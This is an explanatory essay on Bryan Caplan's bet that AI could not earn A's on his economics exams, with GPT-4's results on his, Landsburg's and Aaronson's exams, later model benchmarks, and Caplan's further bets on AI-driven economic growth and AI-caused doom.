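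A different kind of dispute arose over the 2022 midterm, about whether requiring mechanics to have a license will "definitely" raise their wages. A reader of Barnett's post imagined a city with ten mechanics and a license so easy to get that all ten keep working. Supply doesn't fall, so wages don't rise. GPT-4 had made the same point in Barnett's run, alongside its mistaken claim about customers refusing to pay more, and its answer got only 2 marks. In his answer key, Caplan takes it for granted that licensing reduces supply, as his students would have learned to do.

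One reader of Bet On It tried rewording the question. GPT-4 kept responding that nothing in economics is definite, but when the reader changed "definitely" to "almost certainly", it gave the right answer with the right reasoning. It also answered correctly with "definitely" left in when the reader asked for an answer "according to the principles of classical economics". Such a hint would be unfair on an exam, but the result suggests that GPT-4 was better at supply and demand questions than its 3 points from Caplan indicate.

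Nearly all these disputes concern marks that GPT-4 lost. A more neutral answer key would probably have raised its scores, so a biased key can't explain the A's.

### An exam GPT-4 failed

Two days after Caplan announced that GPT-4 had come top of his class, Landsburg reported that it scored 4 out of 90 on his own exam. His students' median score is around 75%, so GPT-4 would have been at or near the bottom of his class. He had earlier tried the older ChatGPT, which scored zero. He wrote on his blog, The Big Questions, that this surprised him a little because he had expected it to get at least a few things right.

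One of the nine questions in *GPT-4 Fails Economics* shows why. A monopolist sells apples, and a competitive industry sells pears. An apple and a pear cost the same, and you would enjoy either equally. Which should you buy if you care about society's gain?

GPT-4 chose the pear. It explained that competitive markets are efficient, and that monopolists produce too little and charge too much. All of that is true, but the right choice is the apple. Competition pushes a price down until it roughly equals the cost of producing one more unit, so a $1 pear uses up about $1 of resources. A monopolist charges more than that cost, so a $1 apple might use up only 80 cents. Suppose either fruit is worth $1.50 to you:

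| | Monopolist's apple | Competitive pear |
|---|---|---|
| Value to you | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Resources used | $0.80 | $1.00 |
| Gain to society | $0.70 | $0.50 |
| Your share of the gain | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Seller's share of the gain | $0.20 | $0 |

You gain 50 cents either way. The other 20 cents go to the monopolist, who is also a member of society. Monopolies are harmful because they sell too few apples, so selling one more is an improvement.

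A clear statement of the relevant theory usually earns most of the marks on Caplan's exams, but it can earn none on Landsburg's. On a Landsburg question about which fruit to buy, GPT-4 applied what it had learned, that monopoly is bad and competition is good, and chose the wrong fruit. On another question, it correctly calculated an amusement park's profit, but Landsburg gave no credit because students should know how to do that before they take his course.

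Many of his questions also depend on noticing that people will change their behavior. In one, 100 people wait in line each day for cheap raspberries, and the government starts giving them free coffee that costs $1 a cup but is worth only 75 cents to them. GPT-4 subtracted the value from the cost and put the waste at $25. Landsburg's answer is $100, because free coffee makes the line more attractive, and people will come earlier until the extra waiting cancels out the pleasure of the coffee. In the amusement-park question, the owner is thinking of building a fence to charge for admission. GPT-4's answer included the admission fee but kept the price of the rides the same. The owner should make the rides cheaper, since visitors will then pay more to get in.

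Caplan's midterms have a few questions like this. Two of them, on credit markets and the licensing of mechanics, require students to trace how a change affects other people, and GPT-4 got its lowest marks in Gray's run on those two. Caplan's exam exposed the same weakness as Landsburg's, but such questions made up a much smaller part of the grade.

Landsburg's answer key also had flaws. In *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, readers argued about how much longer the raspberry line would get, and he admitted to leaving out information and making an arithmetic mistake. The mistake is in his answer of four to a question about how many families will leave a town if its grocery stores merge into a monopoly. With his numbers, the monopoly price is $7.50 a pound and costs each family about $45 a month in lost benefits. No family was willing to pay more than $25 a month for housing there, so all 20 should leave.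 GPT-4 lost its marks on this question for a reason other than arithmetic. It said that there wasn't enough information to answer, although the demand for housing already reflects how much families value living in the town.

GPT-4 could sometimes do better with help. One commenter got the right answer to the fruit question twice in a row by telling it to consider only this purchase and calculate the gain step by step. Landsburg suspected that GPT-4 had found his blog post, but the commenter replied that it had no access to the web. However, the instruction gives away the trick, which is to think about one purchase instead of monopoly in general.

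Most people would fail these questions too. In *What Aspiring Economists Aren't Being Taught*, Landsburg (2024) wrote that most of his students can solve the fruit problem but almost everyone else fails, including many smart lawyers, accountants and scientists. He also asked top economics students at a prestigious college whether Florida's orange growers must have a monopoly if a frost that kills half their crop makes them richer. It doesn't prove that they do, because a monopolist would have held back half the crop without waiting for a frost. All of the students could explain the theory, but they all got the answer wrong. GPT-4 had failed in the same way as some very good economics majors who hadn't taken a course like Landsburg's.

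Barnett also offered Landsburg an even-odds bet that before 2028 an AI would be able to get an A on Landsburg's exams more than 75% of the time.

### A B in quantum computing

In *GPT-4 gets a B on my quantum computing final exam!*, Aaronson tested the model on a subject further from everyday life. He used the 2019 final from his honors course at the University of Texas, which to his knowledge had never been online, and had his head teaching assistant, Justin Yirka, grade GPT-4's answers like any other student's. GPT-4 got 69 points, which Aaronson considered a B. The student average was 74.4, but many of the weakest students had dropped the course before the final.

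GPT-4 got 17 of the 20 true-or-false questions right and did well on concepts, where many students struggle. It was weakest at calculation, where it usually chose the right calculation but made a mistake carrying it out. The true-or-false score may overstate its ability, because only the answers counted, not the explanations. In one case, the answer was right but the explanation was about a different theorem.

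The first published score was 73. Yirka had given all 5 marks to a calculation that went wrong in its first step, and Aaronson cut this to 1 after readers pointed out the mistake. Caplan also missed an error, the lost half meal in GPT-4's steel example. GPT-4's wrong answers are fluent and look like a good student's work, so even an expert can miss them. This is another reason to treat its marks as approximate, though Aaronson's correction didn't change the grade.

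### What newer models can do

The best models kept failing Landsburg's questions for at least another year. In Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg’s Economics Exam* (2024), Tabarrok described trying some of them on Claude 3 Opus, which many people then considered the leading AI. Claude too chose the fruit from the competitive industry. Tabarrok got it to the right answer with several rounds of leading questions, but noted that this isn't much use to someone who doesn't already know the answer. In August 2024 Landsburg wrote that the latest ChatGPT still couldn't solve the problem.

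By the end of 2024, OpenAI had a model called o1 that worked through a problem at length before answering. Sumner hadn't been able to find it, so he asked a smaller model what happens to oil consumption when the price rises, a question ChatGPT had gotten wrong in 2023. He reported on Econlib that December that the smaller model got it wrong too. Several readers then tried o1, which correctly replied that the answer depends on whether supply or demand has changed. One of them timed the response at 16 seconds.

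Sumner was pleased but still thought o1 was a poor economist, because an essay it had written on inflation was full of clichés. Cowen, who had prompted the essay, disagreed. He wrote in Marginal Revolution's *o1 is still doing well on monetary economics* (2024) that o1 usually gives the right answer when economic theory has a clear one. These opinions are compatible, because most exam questions have a clear answer, while economists still dispute the causes of inflation.

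Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Caplan's or Landsburg's exam with a model from 2025 or 2026. A rerun would no longer prove much, since both exams have been online with their answers since 2023 and the fruit problem has appeared in the *Wall Street Journal*. People who test AI have mostly moved on to harder questions. *Writing Humanity's Last Exam*, published by Economist Writing Every Day in 2025, opens with the problem that every leading model can pass an ordinary test. Its author had helped write Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of PhD-level questions chosen because the best models got them wrong.

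The closest recent test in economics is at graduate level. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 unpublished microeconomics problems, covering topics such as monopoly, labor supply and price controls. Each problem takes several steps and has one correct answer. The models got 58.7% right on average, and the best got 83.4%. Adding a short irrelevant passage to each problem lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and models that reason before answering lost about as much as the others. GPT-4 had a similar problem with the fruit question, where the word "monopolist" prompted an argument that didn't apply.

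The average is weak evidence of how well the best AI of late 2026 would do. Some of the 38 models are older, all 38 ran on default settings, and Akimitsu left out two others because of their cost. No students took the test either, so the scores can't be curved into grades. But these problems are considerably harder than an undergraduate midterm, and a model that solves five out of six should answer most of Caplan's questions easily.

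Comparisons of models with specialists have had uneven results. For *EconCausal* (2025), three economists, too few to represent the profession, answered ten questions on each of three economic reasoning tasks. On the hardest task they got 23% right, against 50% for the commercial models. On another they matched the models overall, at about 70%, and did better on one group of questions. *Social Choice Quiz Results* (Peters, 2026) shows the speed of improvement more clearly. It reports scores on a 25-question quiz about the theory of voting, a field that economists and computer scientists share. OpenAI's o3 scored 8, its later GPT-5.2 scored 12 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.

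Aaronson has seen the change in his own field. In 2023 GPT-4 couldn't reliably do his undergraduates' calculations. In *The QMA Singularity* he reported that GPT-5 had supplied a key step in a proof for one of his research papers. In September 2025 he joked that AI had finally come for "the most quintessentially human of all human intellectual activities", proving theorems about quantum complexity (quoted in Willison 2025).

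In the test most like the bet, researchers at the University of Maryland had o3 take law professors' final exams and graded it on the same curve as the students. Its grades ranged from A+ to B, according to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?*. GPT-5.5 did not do noticeably better when they repeated the experiment in 2026. Law professors may want different things from an answer than Caplan does, but a model with grades in that range could still lose the bet for Barnett by getting B's on two of the six exams.

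## What Caplan conceded, what he did not, and his later AI bets

Caplan gave GPT-4 its A's himself and never disputed them. In the spring and summer of 2023 he withdrew his low opinion of the technology and said several times that Barnett would probably win the bet, but he didn't say that he had lost. He has also kept betting against people who expect AI to have enormous effects on economic growth and human survival. GPT-4's grades did little to change his mind about either.

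### What he said after the A

Caplan treated the first A as evidence about AI in general. The post announcing it has the subtitle "When the answers change, I change my mind". In January he had counted DALL-E's failure to draw panels for his graphic novel as evidence against AI. In March, without testing DALL-E again, he wrote that GPT-4's result "sharply raises my odds" that the next version could do the job.

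In the same post he admitted that relying on base rates had failed, but he declined to concede. He had a financial reason to wait. If he owed $1,000 for losing and nothing for winning, a 10–15% chance of winning was worth $100–150 to him, and he would have given that up by conceding. The terms did not require him to settle early.

In April, after GPT-4 got the top score on the new midterm, Caplan compared himself to doubting Thomas, the disciple who would not believe in the resurrection until he had touched the wounds. Caplan wrote, "Now I have done so." He was joking, since he considers religious belief irrational, but the comparison fits the way he thinks about exceptions. In a 2005 debate statement that Caplan (2026) reposted on his blog, he argued from a base rate that because everyone else stays dead, it is absurd to accept one exception without overwhelming evidence. He had also asked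 for strong evidence about AI, and he got it from an exam he had written and graded himself.

Three days later he explained his mistake to The Guardian. He said he had caught people exaggerating about AI before and assumed they still were, but "sometimes you're wrong". The new midterm had also convinced him that GPT-4 wasn't just repeating his published answers.

That summer, Caplan wrote that Barnett "seems likely to beat me" while announcing a second bet against him "on the same theme". He did not give a new probability of winning the exam bet.

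### No concession so far

As of December 2026, nobody has reported a six-exam test, a payment to Barnett or a concession by Caplan. When Caplan announced another AI bet in April 2026, he mentioned his old bet with Yudkowsky but not the one with Barnett.

The silence is weak evidence of who is winning. Barnett has reason to wait because AI keeps improving, and Caplan does because inflation keeps reducing the real value of what he would owe. An early concession from Caplan would be a courtesy, and Barnett doesn't seem to have publicly asked for one.

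The latest known odds on the exam bet are from February 2025, when Manifold's traders gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning. At those odds, not conceding is worth about $70 to him.

Metaculus forecasters expected Caplan to announce his first lost bet sooner. In the latest known version of their forecast, also from February 2025, they put a quarter of their probability before 23 December 2023, half before 9 January 2025 and three-quarters before 11 February 2026. They also gave a 9.8% chance that he would announce no loss before the end of 2029. All three dates have now passed, and excluding the time before them raises that 9.8% to at least 39% (9.8 out of the remaining 25). This is probably too high, because the forecasts were already out of date in February 2025, when half of the probability was on past dates, and because the exam bet's deadline falls 11 months before the question closes.

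Caplan is also likely to lose his climate bet with Bauman. In April 2025, traders in the Manifold market *Will Bryan Caplan win bet that global temperature will not rise more* gave him a 5% chance of winning. But the climate bet can't be settled before the Metaculus question closes, so unless he concedes to Bauman early, the exam bet is more likely to settle that question.

A reader of Bet On It thinks Caplan should concede to Bauman now because the graphs already leave no doubt. The reader was also disappointed that Caplan had said he was right "in spirit". If that report is accurate, Caplan came close to protesting that he was "really right", which his Oath forbids after a loss. He has said nothing similar about GPT-4 and has never suggested that Barnett's side would win on a technicality.

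He has long expected his streak to end. Metaculus quotes him from 2020: "Will I lose eventually? Almost surely, because I'm going to keep betting."

### Ability and economic effect

The Guardian's interviewer asked Caplan whether losing the bet would show that the excitement about AI was justified. Caplan said that GPT-4 had advanced "way more quickly than I expected", so the economic effects would also be bigger and come sooner than he had thought. But he had expected very little effect, so it could be ten times as big as he had thought "and still not be huge".

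He didn't say what he had originally expected, but an example shows how both halves of that answer can be true. Suppose he had thought AI would add 0.05 percentage points to an economy's usual growth of 2% a year. Ten times that would raise growth to 2.5%. After 20 years, the economy would be about 10% larger than without AI, which is a lot of money, but few people would call that a transformed economy.

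He expected a slow start because earlier technologies had taken a long time to spread. By his account, the first telephones date from about 1870, and it took some 80 years to get reliable calls to Europe. Electricity took several decades to spread. He remembered using email for years without a working backspace key, a problem one might have expected someone to fix in three minutes. He said people run into snags whenever they have to adopt a technology. He would find it "pretty amazing" and "almost unprecedented" if GPT transformed the economy within a few years.

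It's reasonable to revise the first belief and keep most of the second. Gray could test GPT-4 by pasting in some questions, but a company that wants to use the model has to find work the model can do, check its answers, reorganize the staff and persuade customers. None of this gets much easier when the model's grade rises from a D to an A.

Caplan's skepticism in January, including his 95% base rate, was already about hype, and economic growth tests that more directly than exam grades do. His focus on growth is therefore weak evidence that he was switching to a claim that was easier to defend, although a commenter on the March post had complained that AI skeptics always move on to a harder question once a program has answered the last one. There is more reason to be suspicious of his claim to have expected "very little effect". He seems to have put no figure on it before GPT-4 appeared, so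 nobody can check whether the effect turns out to be two times or ten times what he expected.

Caplan may also be repeating his mistake. He first relied on a general rule about new technologies, and AI turned out to be an exception. He then relied on another such rule. The second rule has better support, because he could name cases and dates. However, an AI that can do office work might help companies adopt it, whereas telephones and light bulbs didn't help anybody install them.

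### Bottlenecks and copied workers

In the passage Caplan quotes in the growth-bet post, Barnett argues that AI could cause very fast growth by expanding the workforce. Raising a human worker takes many years, but people can manufacture computers much faster and copy software very cheaply. The "population" of AI workers could therefore grow quickly, and those workers could also do research that improves the next generation of AI. Barnett adds that governments might coordinate to slow the process, and that physical limits will eventually stop growth from accelerating, though perhaps only once it is extremely fast by current standards.

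Caplan thinks the limits will bind much sooner. He accuses Barnett of a "severe focusing illusion", the error that Kahneman's maxim warns against. He argues that however good a technology looks, it runs into hundreds of bottlenecks in resources, distribution, other technologies and, above all, politics. Builders, for example, can wait a decade for permits. Ordinary regulation can hold AI back as it did nuclear power, even if nobody sets out to stop it.

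The underlying disagreement between the two men is about how well extra workers can make up for a shortage of everything else. In a common textbook formula, output is proportional to the amount of labor raised to the power of 0.6, with machines, land and the rest held fixed. Doubling the workforce then multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.52. If AI workers were as good as human ones, the world would need only about 55% more workers to produce 30% more output, and copying software might supply them within a year. Caplan's view implies an economy more like a restaurant with one oven, where ten more cooks would serve hardly any more dinners, even if they worked for free.

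The same is true of permits. Suppose a power station needs ten years of approvals and two years of construction. If AI made construction instantaneous, the project would still take ten years instead of twelve. But this example supports Caplan less than it seems to, because a ten-year wait delays a boom without limiting its size. Applications filed in 2028 could lead to a building boom in 2038, before the bet ends in 2043. To rule out fast growth, Caplan needs regulators to limit the total amount built, as he thinks they have with nuclear power.

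He also considers whether an AI could talk regulators into approving everything. He replies that the regulators could ask an AI how to resist, and that there is a limit to how persuasive any being can be. There surely is a limit, but he gives no reason to think it is low enough to prevent an AI from persuading regulators.

One reader answered the political argument better, saying that countries which refuse could be "outcompeted". If countries with a quarter of world output let AI grow freely while the rest grew at 3%, the permissive countries would have to grow by 111% in a year for the world to grow by 30%. If they made up half of the world economy, they would have to grow by 57%. So a few willing governments could eventually win the argument for Barnett, but only after growing very fast for years and becoming a much larger share of the world economy.

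### The bets that express this

Caplan has bet on his view against four people. The last column gives each opponent's break-even probability. In the two end-of-the-world bets, this probability depends on what the money could otherwise earn, which is assumed to be 2% a year after inflation.

| Opponent | The opponent wins if | Deadline | Stakes | Opponent's break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
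| Matthew Barnett | world output rises more than 30% above its previous peak in one year | 1 January 2043 | Caplan's $2,000 against $500, in S&P 500 value | 20% |
| Holden Karnofsky | world output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half | End of 2044 | Caplan's $5,000 against $1,000, plus inflation | 16.7% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI ends the world | 1 January 2030 | Caplan paid $100 and is due $200, plus inflation | 35% |
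| Greg Colbourn | AI ends the world | 1 January 2030 | Caplan paid $250 and is due $500, plus inflation | 46% |

The odds show only that Caplan thinks his opponents' chances of winning are lower than these figures. He would accept the same terms whether he gave Barnett's boom a 10% or a 0.1% chance.

### Barnett and the 30% year

Barnett had already made nearly the same growth bet with Ted Sanders, for twice the money. He could also win the Sanders bet if world energy consumption rose by 30%. The bet with Caplan counts only inflation-adjusted world output.

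At 3% a year, roughly the recent pace, the world economy takes almost nine years to grow by 30%. To win, Barnett needs it to grow that much in a single year at least once before 2043. The increase is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound doesn't count. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 70 and it recovered to 95 the next year, it would have grown by 36%, but Barnett would not win until output passed 130.

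In arguing his side, Caplan overstated Barnett's prediction. He asked how world output was supposed to "more than double in a year" when permits take a decade. Doubling means growth of 100%, more than three times the just over 30% that Barnett needs. The mistake does not affect the outcome, because the written terms decide the bet.

The two men tied the stakes to the stock market because, as Caplan noted, $2,000 would be "a trivial sum" in 2043 if Barnett turned out to be right. This makes the bet better for Barnett than a plain 4:1 bet. If stocks ended up worth ten times their 2023 value after inflation with an AI boom, and three times without one, Barnett would win $20,000 or lose $1,500, and would break even with a 7% chance of winning. But everyone would be much richer in the boom, so each dollar would matter less to him.

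Caplan subtitled the post "I really hope I lose!" A world that produces 30% more in a single year could afford much that it can't now, and he would give up $2,000 to live in it. One reader wanted to bet another $500 on Barnett's side.

### Karnofsky's feast or famine

Karnofsky thinks AI will change the world economy dramatically but can't say whether for better or worse, so he wins either way. Caplan expects AI to be "like electricity or the internet", taking decades "to work its ultimate magic".

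The economy would have to grow by an average of about 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years. At 3% a year, it would be only 1.8 times as large. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost the bet in every earlier 20-year period.

This prediction differs from Barnett's, though both are about explosive growth. Steady growth of 8% for 20 years would multiply output by 4.7 and win the bet for Karnofsky, but no single year would come near the 30% that Barnett needs. One year of 30% growth and 19 years at 3% would satisfy Barnett's condition but multiply output by only 2.3. With the other years at 3%, Karnofsky would need four years of 30% growth. A long boom could meet both conditions, in which case Caplan would lose both bets.

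The terms don't require AI to be the cause. A nuclear war that halved world output would win the bet for Karnofsky. One reader of Bet On It put Karnofsky's chances at about 10% and thought much of that came from the risk of war. Another was tempted by Karnofsky's side and thought it might have more than a 20% chance, though the deadline seemed a bit early. Several readers were pleased that Caplan had given real odds, since he had made many earlier bets at even odds when his side was very likely to win.

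One reader's question about measurement could decide the result. What if AI makes manufactured goods very cheap while services from human beings stay expensive? Take an economy that starts with equal spending on goods and services. AI increases the quantity of goods tenfold and cuts their price by 90%, and services don't change. The growth in output depends on which year's prices the statistician uses:

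| Method | Output compared with the start | Would Karnofsky win? |
|---|---|---|
| Prices from before the change | 5.5 times | Yes |
| Prices from after the change | 1.8 times | No |
| Geometric average of the two | 3.2 times | No |

All three methods adjust for inflation. The first uses each new product's old, high price, and the second uses its new, low price. Official U.S. statistics use a version of the third.

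The terms partly address this problem. The bet depends on what output was "conceptually, as opposed to officially", and Caplan has promised to count strange kinds of production that official figures might miss, such as AIs building things for themselves in outer space. Karnofsky needs a generous standard because Caplan is the judge, and the terms provide one, since Karnofsky also wins if Caplan finds it merely "plausible" that output reached the target. In the example, an honest judge might well find the 5.5 plausible and pay, although the usual method gives 3.2.

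The result could also be very close. One reader, recalling Brexit, thought it would be "incredibly funny" if output reached 3.99 times its 2024 level.

### Betting on the end of the world

The oldest of these bets began as a kind of joke about Caplan's luck. Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one on the Go program AlphaGo's match against the champion Lee Sedol and one on Trump's election. Caplan kept winning his bets, so Yudkowsky asked to bet him that AI would destroy the world before 2030, hoping to exploit both Caplan's tendency to win bets and his own tendency to lose them. In a comment under Caplan's announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance" and that having the world last until 2030 had seemed like the most he could reasonably ask of Caplan's luck.

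Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030. He also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world.

Sumner asked in the comments how this differed from any other loan, and financially it hardly does. Doubling his money in real terms over 13 years would give Caplan a return of about 5.5% a year. He described the bet as mainly a prediction that real interest rates would stay below that level. He thought such high rates very unlikely, but still "vastly more likely" than Yudkowsky's doomsday. Like any lender, he also risks the borrower forgetting or being unable to pay. One reader thought this risk mattered more to the bet's value than the risk of the world ending.

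At a real return of 2%, Yudkowsky could turn his $100 into about $129 by 2030. He comes out ahead on average only if the chance of having to repay $200 is below 65%, which means a chance of doom above 35%. Someone who puts the risk at 30% and someone who puts it at zero should both take Caplan's side, so the bet can't show which view a person holds. A win for Caplan also wouldn't refute anyone who expects the disaster in 2035.

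Caplan described the argument for doom to The Guardian as the belief that an AI able to improve itself will reach infinite intelligence in an instant. He asked why this would be infinite when nothing else ever has been. That is a good answer to the argument as he put it, but the argument doesn't depend on infinite intelligence. An AI that was merely much better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering could be dangerous enough, and it could take years to reach that level.

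In April 2026 Caplan found a second opponent, Greg Colbourn (Caplan spelled it "Colburn"). Colbourn had already made a similar bet with a donor to animal charities who puts the yearly risk of human extinction at one in ten million. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, the donor's account of that bet, quotes Colbourn's view that human-level AI was zero to five years away, with a roughly 90% chance of doom if it came. Given that estimate, the bet with Caplan favors Colbourn if he thinks such an AI has a slightly better than even chance of arriving and doing its damage before 2030.

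The terms are much better for Caplan than in 2017. He doubles his money in under four years, a real return of about 21% a year. Caplan "scoff[s]" at the idea that AI will drive humanity to extinction, but in the same post he grants that AI has developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected. He adds that people who fear AI should now find it easier to foresee his defeat. So in 2026 he still held both positions he had reached in 2023, that AI was progressing surprisingly fast and that the dramatic predictions about its effects were wrong.

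He added that he had never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last few years. He thinks anyone who took the belief seriously "obviously" would. The challenge is fair but weaker than he suggests. Banks want monthly payments and don't lend large sums to people who plan to spend the money on holidays, and someone who thinks there is a 40% chance of doom still sees a 60% chance of having to repay the debts.

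### Economists and technologists in 2026

On growth, Caplan is now close to the mainstream of his profession. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5% a year, only a little above the usual projections. The average economist saw a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Even assuming rapid progress, with AI better than people at most mental and physical tasks, economists forecast growth of just 3.5%. The experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the gap between economists and AI researchers to "weak links", or bottlenecks, and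 cites work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is only 4% higher by 2040. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones also thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. Some technologists expect far more growth. MacAskill's group, which includes the AI researcher Samuel Albanie, wins its bet with Moll's group if US output per person rises by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Tabarrok, whose praise of ChatGPT helped prompt Caplan's bet, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that he would side with Moll. Cowen, who had sent Caplan enthusiastic emails, gave a talk summarized in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), in which he expected "human bottlenecks" to limit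 AI to raising growth from about 2% to 2.5%.
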